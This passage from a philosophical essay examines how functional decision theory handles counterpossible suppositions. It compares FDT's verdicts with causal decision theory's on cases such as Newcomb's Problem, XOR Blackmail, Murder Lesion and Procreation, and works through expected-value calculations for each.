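Kocurek applies this literature directly to FDT. He thinks the problem of counterpossibles depends on two premises, both of which he challenges: that FDT requires agents to assign probabilities to counterpossibles, and that nobody has a satisfactory account of them.

His challenge to the first premise depends on an ambiguity that is easier to see in another example. "If the number of planets were seven" could mean that there was one fewer planet, which is possible. It could also mean that eight, the actual number of planets, was itself seven, which is impossible. Similarly, an agent who supposes that her decision algorithm recommends two-boxing might be supposing that she has a different algorithm, one that recommends it, or that the algorithm she actually has gives a different answer. Philosophers call the first reading de dicto and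 the second de re, and only the de re supposition is impossible.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Levinstein use the de re reading. Kocurek argues that this reading is irrelevant to most people because they do not know which algorithm describes their deliberation. He thinks the de dicto reading arguably gives FDT the verdicts its defenders want: one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem, smoking in the smoking lesion problem, and staying in Damascus. In Newcomb's Problem, for example, if the agent's algorithm had recommended two-boxing, the predictor would very probably have foreseen it and left box B empty.

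FDT would then not need impossible worlds in many cases, but it would still need a similarity ordering. In some possible worlds the agent has had a two-boxing algorithm all her life, and the predictor has detected it. In others her algorithm changes to two-boxing a moment after the predictor leaves, and box B is full. Kocurek treats the algorithm as a common cause of the prediction and the act, which favors the first kind of world. Lewis's rules for ordinary similarity seem to favor the second, because they keep the past unchanged for as long as possible.

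The de dicto reading also threatens a verdict that Kocurek does not discuss. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, and the two acquired the same algorithm independently. On the de dicto reading, if the agent had a different algorithm, her twin would presumably still have the original one, so the agent should defect. On the de re reading, the algorithm they share gives a different output, so both choices change and she should cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares want FDT to make use of agreement without a common cause, as between the human and alien calculators, and the de dicto reading prevents this.

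### When an agent knows her own algorithm

Kocurek does not think the impossible supposition can always be avoided. He identifies a principle, which he calls Counterfactual Robustness, that makes the two readings equivalent when combined with some modest assumptions. Let *D* stand for the agent's algorithm, whichever it may be, and *d* for the particular algorithm she actually has. The principle requires that

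P(*D* = *d*, supposing *D* recommends *a*) = P(*D* = *d*, supposing *d* recommends *a*) = 1

In words, however she supposes that her algorithm recommends act *a*, she is certain that she would still have her actual algorithm. People rarely satisfy this. Kocurek imagines exceptions, such as someone who learns her algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. The principle may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code, and he notes that FDT's developers had artificial agents in mind from the start.

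However, reading its source code isn't quite enough for a program to satisfy the principle. The program may be certain which algorithm it runs and still conclude that it would have been a different program if it had recommended two-boxing. It must also be certain that it would have run the same algorithm in that case, which the code doesn't establish.

In a footnote, Kocurek observes that the principle conflicts with Nolan's. There are possible worlds where the agent has a different algorithm that recommends two-boxing, and Nolan puts all of them closer than any impossible world where her actual algorithm recommends two-boxing. So when she makes the de dicto supposition, she should be certain that she would have a different algorithm, and the first probability in the formula is 0 rather than 1. Nolan's principle therefore affects which supposition an agent ends up making, even though it can't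 rank the two worlds in our test. A defender who wants the de re reading must either state the supposition about the particular algorithm from the start or reject Nolan's principle.

### Changing what the words mean

For agents who do need the de re reading, Kocurek turns to the second premise. He points out that philosophers already have several kinds of accounts of counterpossibles. Some extend the similarity ordering to impossible worlds. Others add necessary facts to causal graphs, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares do. He favors a third kind, based on reinterpreting words, which he also uses to defend the coherence of impossible suppositions.

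In Kocurek's method, an agent evaluates a counterpossible by considering pairs of a world and an interpretation of her words that make the antecedent true, and checking whether they also make the consequent true. Kocurek says this explains how people can know counterpossibles, since they already know how to reason about what a sentence would mean under another interpretation. In earlier work, he and Ethan Jerzak showed that for a simple language of conditionals, the method yields the same logic as impossible worlds.

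The method raises the ordering problem again in Newcomb's Problem. Let "*f*" be the agent's name for her function. To make "*f* outputs two-boxing" true, she can reinterpret "*f*" as a name for some other function that does output two-boxing. She then has to choose a world to go with that interpretation:

- She could keep the sentence "the predictor's model computes *f*" true. The model must then compute the new function, so she considers a world where it outputs two-boxing and box B is empty.
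- She could keep the actual world and change only what "*f*" means. The predictor's model still computes the old function, and box B is full.

She could even keep the meaning of "*f*" and let "two-boxing" mean taking one box. The supposition is then true in the actual world, but she learns nothing from it about what would happen if she took both boxes.

Kocurek leaves it to context to determine which reinterpretations are reasonable, and he grants that the problem in a sense remains. We now have to choose between pairs of a world and an interpretation instead of between worlds alone.

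His suggestion that artificial agents might learn which orderings work best could settle the choice of ordering in some cases. Suppose a developer trains many programs on Newcomb's Problem, each with its own ordering, and the predictor examines each program before filling the box. Programs that use the lockstep ordering earn $990,000 on average and those that use the fixed-prediction ordering earn $11,000, so training favors lockstep. But if the developer scores each choice against what the other choice would have earned from the same boxes, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. The developer has to decide which comparison measures success, and a CDT agent and an FDT agent would decide differently.

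The result also depends on whom the programs meet. In prisoner's dilemmas against their own copies, programs that treat the other player's choice as changing with theirs earn $1,000,000 each, while those that hold it fixed earn $1,000. Against opponents whose choices have nothing to do with theirs, holding the other player's choice fixed always earns $1,000 more. A program trained on both could learn to tell copies from unrelated opponents. With an opponent who resembles it only slightly, it would have to extrapolate, and several orderings could fit its training equally well but differ on how to treat that opponent.

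## Are intuitive judgements enough in the test cases?

FDT's defenders do not claim to have found the right ordering of impossible worlds. They usually reply that an agent can do without one, because she can tell well enough what would change if her function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow class of counterpossibles, such as those about how a predictor's prediction would change with her function's output. People already have some skill at this, since they notice when others are predicting them and think about what their choices imply for those predictions.

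The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can ask what she would expect to find if it turned out to be false. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent, by their own account, is almost certain that she one-boxes and that box B is full, and when she considers taking both boxes she still imagines box B as probably empty. She is more like a mathematician who has read the proof of a theorem and wonders what numbers would have been like if it had been false.

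Skill at reasoning about other people's predictions of us is closer to what she needs. But a shopkeeper tempted to cheat a regular customer can think about what the customer may find out later and what she expects from his past conduct, without supposing that a function has an output it doesn't have. So people can reason about predictions, but it is less clear that they do it by evaluating counterpossibles.

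Levinstein and Soares give a more specific version of the reply in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). They give an agent "dependency hypotheses", each of which lists, for every act, what the world would be like if her algorithm output that act. They say that in all the problems they discuss it is "clear what the dependency hypotheses should be". The main reason is the lockstep rule that all copies of a function change together, whatever the right theory of counterpossibles turns out to be.

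### Death on Olympus and XOR Blackmail

In Death on Olympus, Death again tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow, having already predicted where she will be. She can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501. After subtracting the $1,001 fee, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

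| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice. Olympus pays less than either city in every column, so she never climbs it. Under the lockstep rule, Death is wherever the agent goes, so each city pays $0 and Olympus pays $500, and FDT recommends the climb.

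The lockstep rule is enough here because Death is a perfect predictor and, as Levinstein and Soares put it, effectively has a copy of the agent. With a less perfect Death, the verdict would be much more sensitive to his accuracy than in Newcomb's Problem. Suppose that, wherever she went, Death would be there with probability *r*. A city would be worth (1 − *r*) × $1,000 and Olympus *r* × $500 − (1 − *r*) × $1, so she should climb only if *r* is above about 0.67. In Newcomb's Problem, a shift in probability of more than one in a thousand was enough to favour one-boxing. If Death knew her only roughly, she would have to judge how much of his prediction changes with her output, and the rule about copies would not help with that.

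XOR Blackmail requires a second judgement, about what stays the same. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, and also predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter in exactly two cases, when she has no termites and would pay, and when she has termites and would not pay. She receives the letter, which explains this policy, and must decide whether to pay.

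An EDT agent pays. Given that the letter has come, paying means that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means that she has them and loses $1,000,000. An FDT agent holds the termites fixed. Let *t* be her probability of having them. If her function outputs paying, she gets the letter only when the house is sound, so her expected loss is

*t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000

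If it outputs refusing, her expected loss is *t* × $1,000,000, which is smaller. (Levinstein and Soares charge her the $1,000 whether or not the letter comes, which makes paying look slightly worse but leaves the verdict the same.)

The lockstep rule alone does not yield this verdict. The agent has the letter and supposes that her output and the prediction change together. Given the predictor's policy, she must then also suppose either that the letter never came or that a different fact holds about whether her house has termites. If she supposes that the letter still came and changes the fact about termites, she gets the same figures as EDT and pays.

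Ordinary causal knowledge tells the agent that the letter should change and the termites should not, because the predictor sent the letter partly because of the prediction, which had no influence on the termites. So once she accepts that the prediction changes with her output, she needs no further intuition about impossible worlds. She does then consider a situation in which the letter in her hand was never sent. Schwarz objects to this kind of reasoning in ordinary blackmail cases, where he thinks it irrelevant that a different sort of person would not have received the threat. But he objects there to choosing on the basis of such a situation, and he can accept that supposing a different output leads to it.

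### The psychopath button

Other cases in the same paper are less clear, such as the philosopher Andy Egan's example of a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would much rather live in a world without psychopaths, but she would rather live alongside them than die. Levinstein and Soares admit that there are several ways to model her choice for FDT. They prefer to treat psychopathy as a disposition to act in certain ways. On that model, she would be a psychopath if her algorithm output pressing, so she refrains. A footnote describes an alternative in which psychopathy bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her acts directly.

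They assign no payoffs, but some invented ones show that the choice of model can matter. Suppose she values a world without psychopaths at 10, her own death at −100 and the status quo at 0, and thinks there is a 5% chance that she is a psychopath. If that chance stays the same whichever output she supposes, pressing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and she should press. If pressing would make it certain that she was a psychopath, pressing is worth −100, and she should refrain.

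A defender can say that these are two different conditions with the same name, and that the right graph is obvious once someone explains which one the story is about. This is a good reply to the charge that FDT gives no verdict, but it doesn't fully establish the verdict that Levinstein and Soares want. A psychopath is someone who would behave badly in many circumstances, and the agent supposes a different output in only one. A woman who would press this button but would otherwise be kind all her life might not be a psychopath. To conclude that she would be one, the agent has to suppose that her outputs in similar circumstances would change too. Those circumstances are different inputs, so the lockstep rule doesn't determine whether those outputs would change.

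### Murder Lesion

Murder Lesion, a case from James Joyce, looks like a counterexample to FDT. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot and wants only what is best for her fellow citizens. Their lives will improve if she shoots and hits him, but he will make their lives much worse if she shoots and misses. In her population, 20% of people have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss, while 10% of those without it shoot, and they always hit. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0.

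If the chance of having the lesion stays at 20% when she supposes that her function outputs shooting, then shooting is worth

0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

and she should shoot. But if the lesion varies with her choice as it does in the population, her chance of having it, given that she shoots, is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 2/3

Shooting is then worth 2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10, or about −16.7, so she should not shoot. The two acts are equally good when the chance that she has the lesion is 25%. The verdict therefore changes if supposing that she shoots raises that chance more than five percentage points above the base rate.

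Levinstein and Soares have a principled reason to reject the second calculation. FDT is a deterministic function, so a lesion can't change what it outputs for a given set of inputs, just as it can't change the sum of two numbers. The lesion can only affect whether the agent acts on the output. The argument doesn't depend on any assumption about whether she ought to shoot.

However, the case doesn't specify how the lesion and the function together produce the act, so they call it underspecified from FDT's point of view. In the version they work out, the lesion affects whether people are wired to shoot or to refrain. With probability *y*, the wiring determines the act, and otherwise people do whatever FDT recommends. Since *y* is the same with and without the lesion, FDT being in control is no evidence about the lesion. Outputting shooting therefore adds (1 − *y*) × 2 = 2 − 2*y*, and FDT recommends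 shooting whenever it has any control.

They allow that filling in the details differently could change the correct answer, and an example is easy to construct. The table gives two versions. FDT outputs shooting in version A and refraining in version B. Both keep Joyce's statistics, in which 80% of people with the lesion shoot and 10% of people without it do.

| | A, lesion | A, no lesion | B, lesion | B, no lesion |
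|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots regardless | 70% | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Acts on FDT's output | 10% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Refrains regardless | 20% | 90% | 0% | 85% |

FDT's output makes a difference only to the people in the middle row. In version A, the output "shoot" adds 0.2 × 0.1 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.2, so FDT recommends shooting. In version B, the output "shoot" adds 0.2 × 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = −0.8, so FDT recommends refraining.

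The verdicts differ because, in version B, people with the lesion are more likely than others to act on their reasoning. The ordering of impossible worlds does not explain the difference, since the supposition leaves the lesion unchanged in both versions. The greater likelihood is an ordinary fact about the population, and a defender can reasonably complain that Joyce's story leaves it out. But then intuition did not make the dependency hypotheses clear, since Levinstein and Soares had to add a mechanism first.

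Yudkowsky and Soares do something similar with the smoking lesion problem. In their version, the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and therefore which of two decision functions she runs. She can't tell which one she is running. Neither function's output depends on the lesion, so her chance of having the lesion stays the same when she supposes that one of the functions gives a different output.

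### Procreation

In the cases so far, FDT's defenders chose the problem or supplied the missing details. Schwarz, however, devised Procreation as an objection to FDT. In this case, a woman is deciding whether to have children, and her father may have faced the same choice. Schwarz says only that there is a significant probability that she would not exist if FDT recommended against having children. He concludes that FDT tells her to have them, and that FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents.

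Whether FDT recommends this depends on the probability *d*. With the values from before (30 for a childless life, 10 for a miserable one and 0 for not existing), not having children is worth (1 − *d*) × 30, which is less than 10 only if *d* is above two thirds. So a reader who imagines a probability of 80% and one who imagines 50% will disagree about what FDT recommends, even if they understand the theory in the same way.

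The commenter on Schwarz's post who denied that the father's choice was the same had a more basic objection. If the father's own existence was not at stake, FDT would have told him to remain childless, and his daughter would not be here to ask the question. So his problem must have differed from hers, and the commenter thought any such difference would break the link between their choices. A comment from 2019 had turned this into a regress. If the father had the same reason as his daughter, he must have got it from his own father, and so on back to a first ancestor who had no such reason and therefore no children.

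Schwarz's reply, that she needs only some reason to believe the choice was the same, is better than it may seem because it also stops the regress. A decision function takes an agent's beliefs as input, whether or not they are true. The first ancestor could have believed, falsely but on good evidence, that his own father had followed FDT in the same predicament. His function would then have had the same relevant input as hers, and he would have had children for the same reason.

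Schwarz also asked for FDT to be properly applied to the case, instead of "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement". The request is fair, because the claim that any difference between two problems breaks the link is itself a claim about what would change in an impossible situation. That claim is also too strong for a defender of one-boxing, since a predictor's model of the agent rarely receives exactly the same input as the agent either.

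The blogger Heighn defends FDT differently in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, agreeing with Schwarz that FDT recommends having children but calling the case unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair, roughly, if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. In Procreation the father follows FDT whatever theory his daughter follows, so according to Heighn she suffers for her theory rather than her choice. Heighn therefore proposes a version in which the father followed the same theory as his daughter. In that version, if *d* is 80% and we count the chance of never being born, FDT agents can expect 10 and CDT agents 0.2 × 30 = 6.

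Heighn also describes a mirror image of Schwarz's case, in which the father followed CDT, and says that FDT agents would live happily in it while CDT agents would not exist. It is hard to see why, since both kinds of agent have a father who followed CDT, and he would have declined to have either of them. They differ only if we take the FDT agent's existence for granted but ask, for the CDT agent, what would have happened if CDT recommended staying childless. That amounts to using FDT's own suppositions to compare the theories.

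In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the blogger omnizoid argued that FDT agents could do better by following CDT. Heighn replied in *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 3* that following CDT was not one of the options, since the choice was only whether to have children. Even if Heighn is right about fairness, that affects only whether the case counts against FDT. It leaves open whether FDT recommends having children, and some readers of Heighn's first post were unsure that it does. One doubted that the two choices were linked closely enough and suggested that the father might just have made a mistake. Another found the scenario underspecified.

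### Do the intuitions depend on the verdicts?

Schwarz thinks it rational to take both boxes, yet he shares the judgements of FDT's defenders about what would change, at least for agents who follow the same theory. So the judgement that copies change together does not come from a wish to one-box, although a critic may suspect that FDT's defenders work backwards from the acts they want to recommend. When Schwarz explains FDT, he says that if it recommended two-boxing, every FDT agent in history would two-box, and the predictor would probably have foreseen it. In a later comment, he discusses a plane whose several pilots all follow FDT and have so far all voted to continue. He says that if FDT had advised them to divert, then presumably they would all have voted to divert in the past. He thinks it crazy to base a choice on this supposition, but he has no trouble making it.

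There is less agreement about predictors who don't run a copy. Heighn and omnizoid also argued about MacAskill's example of a person who inspects a lesion-like condition and puts money in the box if it will lead someone to one-box. Omnizoid thinks the prediction depends on the agent's output, whether or not the person runs the agent's algorithm to make it. Heighn thinks the two are merely correlated, as in the smoking lesion problem. They may partly have different facts in mind, since omnizoid describes the person as looking at the agent's brain, including the decision theory she will use, while in MacAskill's example the person looks only at the condition. But each judgement also suits the writer who makes it. Omnizoid's implies that FDT's verdict changes implausibly when a person comes between the condition and the money, while Heighn's implies that it doesn't change.

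Yudkowsky and Soares themselves find it hard to put much faith in some intuitions in this area, because they are so sensitive to how a story is told. In a case from Derek Parfit that they discuss, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 once they arrive. They point out that this has the same structure as Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes. In both, the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if someone predicts that she will give up $1,000 after getting it. Yet some philosophers think that she should pay the driver but take both boxes.

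Those intuitions are about what the agent should do. Intuitions about what would change if her output changed might be more stable, but Yudkowsky and Soares give no evidence of this, and the contrast between the appointment book and the eye-color predictor suggests that these intuitions can also depend on the details of a story.

Levinstein and Soares also apply different standards to the two theories in Murder Lesion. They say that if nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion, CDT agents will still sometimes shoot and will lose 7.5 on average. They call this irrational because agents who never shoot predictably do better. They accept that FDT agents who shoot may also do worse on average than those who refrain, but attribute this to factors that FDT agents can't control. A defender of CDT could reply that CDT agents can't control whether they have the lesion either.

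### Do the test cases support FDT elsewhere?

Levinstein and Soares say that their cases have relatively unambiguous correct verdicts and therefore count strongly in favor of FDT over CDT. They do not treat Newcomb's Problem as decisive, because people's intuitions about it are so divided. If they are right about every case they use, the verdicts support the assumptions FDT needs to reach them, chiefly that copies and near-perfect models change with the agent's output and that termites do not. But these assumptions are compatible both with a rule on which only near-perfect models change and with a rule on which rough approximations change too. The cases are equally good evidence for either rule, so an agent can't use them to decide which rule to apply to a predictor who knows her only slightly.

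Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the related worry that FDT might do well in "hand-picked dilemmas" only because those dilemmas reward a mistaken view of what an agent controls. They answer that FDT agents are no more deluded than CDT agents. Even if that is true, the dilemmas may still be unrepresentative.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want FDT to guide agents who are not exact copies of one another. In one of their examples, each of ten agents can spend $1,000 to vote and will receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. It is common knowledge that they all follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that each agent will vote because she sees that the others will reason as she does. But ten people who follow the same theory can still have different beliefs and goals, and so apply the theory to different inputs.

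How closely their choices must be linked depends on the form of the link. If the other nine would vote as a block when her function outputs voting, she should vote if the chance that they would do so is above 0.1%. If each of the nine would vote independently with probability *k*, she should vote only if *k*⁹ is above 0.001, so *k* must be above about 0.46. Experience of other people may give her a fair idea of how similar they are to her, but it is much less likely to tell her whether they would change together or independently if her function had a different output. The verdict can depend on this when each person's chance of voting is between 0.1% and 46%.

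## Does causal decision theory have the same gap?

FDT's defenders also reply that CDT is no better off. A CDT agent too has to imagine acts she will not perform, and someone has to specify what else would be different if she performed them. If nobody has settled that for CDT either, the gap in FDT is no reason to prefer CDT. The reply takes several forms, and CDT shares some of FDT's difficulties much more fully than others.

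### Was ordinary closeness once as vague?

Philosophers struggled with "would" conditionals long before they considered impossible ones. As Dohrn recounts, Nelson Goodman took up the problem in 1947 with the example of a dry match. We conclude that the match would have lit if someone had struck it because we hold fixed the fact that it was dry. But the match also did not light, and if we held that fact fixed instead, we would conclude that the match would not have been dry. Goodman proposed holding fixed only the facts that would still have been true if someone had struck the match, and he saw that this was circular. Yudkowsky and Soares's instruction to change whatever subjunctively depends on the output is circular in the same way.

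Lewis's 1973 account replaced Goodman's question with one about similarity, which was still vague. In a 1975 review of Lewis's book, Kit Fine showed that the vagueness mattered. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it, a tiny fault stops the signal, and life goes on as before is far more similar to ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war. So if overall similarity decides which worlds are closest, the account implies that there would have been no war.

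Lewis answered in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) by ranking what counts towards closeness, starting with the most important:

1. avoiding big, widespread violations of the actual laws of nature;
2. matching the actual world exactly across as much of space and time as possible;
3. avoiding even small, local violations of the laws;
4. matching the actual world approximately, which counts for little or nothing.

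Lewis called the violations "miracles". In the closest world where Nixon presses the button, history matches ours until shortly beforehand, when a small miracle makes a few of his neurons fire differently. After that the laws hold and the missiles launch. A second small miracle in the wiring would prevent the war, but it would not restore an exact match, because Nixon would remember pressing the button and his fingerprint would be on it. Removing every trace would take a big miracle. A world with the second small miracle is therefore less close, since it adds a violation and gains only an approximate match.

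Lewis chose this ranking to make conditionals that people already accept come out true, not by thinking about what similarity means. A defender of FDT could try the same with impossible worlds. Her first priority might be to avoid worlds where one function gives different outputs on the same input in different places, her second to change as few other mathematical facts as possible, and her third to match particular facts as far as possible.

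This ranking does quite well on three counts: it makes exact copies change together, leaves the electrons unchanged, and lets an agent take the $20 bill without worrying about the stranger who has her wallet. But a predictor's rough model computes a slightly different function from the agent's, and the ranking leaves that function's output unchanged because it is a separate mathematical fact. Box B therefore stays full, and FDT recommends two-boxing. To get one-boxing, the defender would have to add a clause about preserving the resemblance between functions and say how much resemblance is enough.

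Lewis could check each clause against examples like Nixon's button, which people judge the same way whatever they think about Newcomb's Problem. The pair of calculators can be a similar test case for exact copies. Rough models have no such agreed set of examples, and the disputed cases are mostly the ones a ranking would have to settle.

Lewis's ranking did not end the argument about ordinary conditionals either. Some philosophers reject miracles and say that the closest worlds obey our laws exactly, with a slightly different past all the way back. Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses another difficulty. You decline to buy lottery ticket 17, and 17 then wins in a random draw. It seems that if you had bought the ticket, you would have won, so we hold the result of the draw fixed. But if the company had used a second, identical machine, 17 might not have won,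 so in this case we don't hold the result fixed. Kment explains the difference by our causal beliefs. We believe that buying a ticket has no effect on the draw, while the choice of machine helped produce the result. He therefore adds to the ranking the criterion that a close world should match ours in later facts that the agent's decision does not causally affect. On this view, we need to know what causes what before we can say which worlds are closest.

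### Horgan's two readings

Even with Lewis's ranking, "would" conditionals can be read in more than one way. This matters for CDT because Allan Gibbard and William Harper's influential 1978 version evaluates an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem* (1981), Terry Horgan argued that the verdict in Newcomb's Problem depends on which reading is used.

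On the standard reading, the past stays the same whichever act the agent chooses, so the formula recommends two-boxing. On the "backtracking" reading, we reason back from the act to what must have led to it. If she took one box, she would have been the sort of person who takes one box, and the predictor would have noticed. Box B would then probably be full if she one-boxed and empty if she two-boxed, so the same formula recommends one-boxing. Horgan thought the backtracking reading was the right one for this problem.

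Schwarz accepts that a highly reliable predictor can make the backtracking reading available, but he thinks the standard reading remains available too, and is much more salient when the predictor is less reliable. He adds that if Yudkowsky and Soares mean that an agent would find a million dollars if she took one box, they should present FDT as a special case of CDT as Gibbard and Harper conceive it, and argue for that claim about English.

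So CDT's formula does not specify which ordering of worlds to use. Its defenders choose the standard reading because it tracks what an agent can bring about, and they think she should care about that. FDT's defenders can similarly say that an agent should care about what depends on her decision function. But people could tell causes from mere correlations long before anyone proposed CDT, and they have had much less practice with subjunctive dependence.

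FDT's defenders can't simply adopt Horgan's second reading either. Reasoning back from the act to its origins seems to work just as well in the smoking lesion problem. If the agent smoked, it would probably be because she had the lesion. An agent who reasoned this way would refrain, as EDT recommends, but FDT recommends smoking.

### Learning what causes what

CDT requires an account of what causes what. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the agent starts with a causal graph. They ask FDT's critics to allow a graph of subjunctive dependence on the same terms. In his comments on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski reports that Yudkowsky had made this point in an earlier document, and concludes that the two theories have the same level of "promissory-note-ness".

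However, there are established methods for finding the causal graph. Judea Pearl and others have shown how patterns in data can rule out some graphs. Suppose that rain is unrelated to whether the neighbor runs his sprinkler, but that on days when the pavement is wet and there has been no rain, the sprinkler has nearly always been on. Barring coincidence, these facts fit arrows from rain and sprinkler to the pavement, but not arrows from the pavement to the other two. Where several graphs fit the data, researchers can often use an experiment to choose between them. To find out whether smoking causes cancer in the world of the lesion problem, they could randomly assign people to smoke or abstain. The two groups would get cancer equally often.

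Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that finding such a method for subjunctive dependence is an open problem. They grant that, without one, their formula rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" than CDT's, and they are unsure whether Pearl's framework could accommodate one.

One obstacle is that an experimenter has to decide what to change. Suppose a robot and its exact copy play a prisoner's dilemma. If an engineer edits the code in the first robot so that it defects, the copy will still cooperate. If she instead edits the file that both robots load their code from, both will defect. Both results are clear, but they don't establish which edit corresponds to supposing that the robots' function has a different output. Causal experiments also require assumptions, since no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. But medical researchers who disagree about how a drug would affect a patient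 can usually agree on what it would mean to give it to him.

Demski doubts that the contrast is this sharp. He imagines a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself. Since the copy always makes the same move as the robot, he suggests, the robot might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to work out that the two run on separate computers. Standard methods of testing for causes were not designed for agents who are unsure of logical facts. Demski thinks that such an agent, using these methods naively, would tend to treat logical dependence like physical dependence and draw the causal arrow FDT needs.

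Demski does not claim this would be a good foundation for FDT, since the arrow would be there by "unprincipled accident". The arrow would also disappear under a better experiment. If the robot chose by a truly random device that the copy did not share, the two would match only half the time, and the robot would learn that its acts do not affect the copy. Pearl's tests depend on breaking the link between a variable and whatever normally determines it, and the link between the robots is what FDT is meant to preserve. Demski's example shows that an agent might find it hard to learn the facts CDT requires, but it doesn't provide a way to learn those FDT requires.

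### Does CDT suppose impossible things?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT agents rely on impossible suppositions too. Say a CDT agent faces a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. If asked what would have happened had he taken only box B, he answers that he would have left with nothing. He is imagining that a perfect predictor made a mistake just this once.

They think this habit gives terrible results when Death is the predictor. In their version, surviving is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and he can buy a truly random coin for $1. If he lets the coin choose his city, he has a 50% chance of escaping. Otherwise Death will certainly find him. But a CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of his choice when he compares the two cities, so at least one city always seems to offer him a 50% chance or better. The coin therefore seems to add nothing, and he doesn't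 buy it. Schwarz replies that most defenders of CDT would deny that the theory gets such cases wrong.

Whether or not CDT's advice is bad, the supposition behind it is possible, unlike FDT's. Even a predictor who has never been wrong could be wrong once, so the CDT agent is imagining something that happens in some possible worlds, though he is sure it won't happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more serious version of the charge, that CDT requires us to suppose that the agent's physical act changes while the output of her decision function stays the same. Schwarz disputes this. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function outputs one-boxing. He thinks even Pearl's theory plausibly doesn't require anything impossible here, and the versions of CDT due to Lewis, James Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly don't.

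If the agent's deterministic function outputs two-boxing, then in the world Schwarz imagines she must be running some other function, at least for a moment. This is Kocurek's de dicto reading. Lewis's ranking supplies a suitable world, in which a small miracle in her brain makes her reason differently after the predictor has left and just before she chooses. That world violates our laws of nature but no law of logic or mathematics.

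Demski tried to rule out this reply by arguing that physics is mathematics. If the universe is a mathematical structure, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed, then supposing that a particle is somewhere else means supposing that a mathematical structure differs from how it must be. A CDT agent who came to believe Tegmark should still be able to make decisions, so CDT would need an account of impossible suppositions too.

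Another commenter answered that physics can often be described as a dynamical system, a rule that takes a system's state at one moment and gives its state at the next. We can ask what the rule gives if we suddenly change the state. The sudden change breaks physical law, but the question is well defined. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument, adding that one would have to say more than "physics is math".

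The commenter's answer shows how the two theories differ. A CDT agent asks what the rule gives for a different input. This is like asking what 6288 + 1049 is, which has an ordinary answer, 7337. An FDT agent asks what would follow if the rule gave a different output for the same input, as if 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that even if CDT did involve impossible worlds, FDT would require much more information about them. A CDT agent would need to know only about ordinary features of such a world, such as what is in the box, while an FDT agent needs to know whether a second algorithm would also have had a different output. The blogger adds that CDT never considers a situation in which the initial conditions determine one act and the agent performs another, because CDT does not hold those conditions fixed. But Lewis's ranking does keep the distant past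 the same and uses a miracle to make the different act possible, which can cause problems for a CDT agent.

### A bet about yesterday

Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the state of the universe yesterday settles what everyone does today. If an agent is going to keep her arm down, then in any world where she raises it, either yesterday was different or our laws do not hold exactly. CDT needs a rule for which of the two to assume. The choice usually makes no difference, but Arif Ahmed devised bets where it does.

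In one that Kment presents, the agent is certain of determinism. Let P be the claim that the state of the universe yesterday at noon, together with our actual laws, guarantees that she will not raise her arm now. She bets on P by what she does with her arm:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Keeps it down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

If she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that she should keep it down. But P concerns only yesterday and the actual laws, and nothing she does now affects either. On Lewis's ranking, P therefore has the same probability *p* whatever she supposes about her arm:

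EU(raising) = *p* × $10 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = 11*p* − 1

EU(keeping it down) = *p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $10 = 11*p* − 10

Raising her arm comes out $9 better for every value of *p*, so under CDT she should choose a certain loss over a certain gain.

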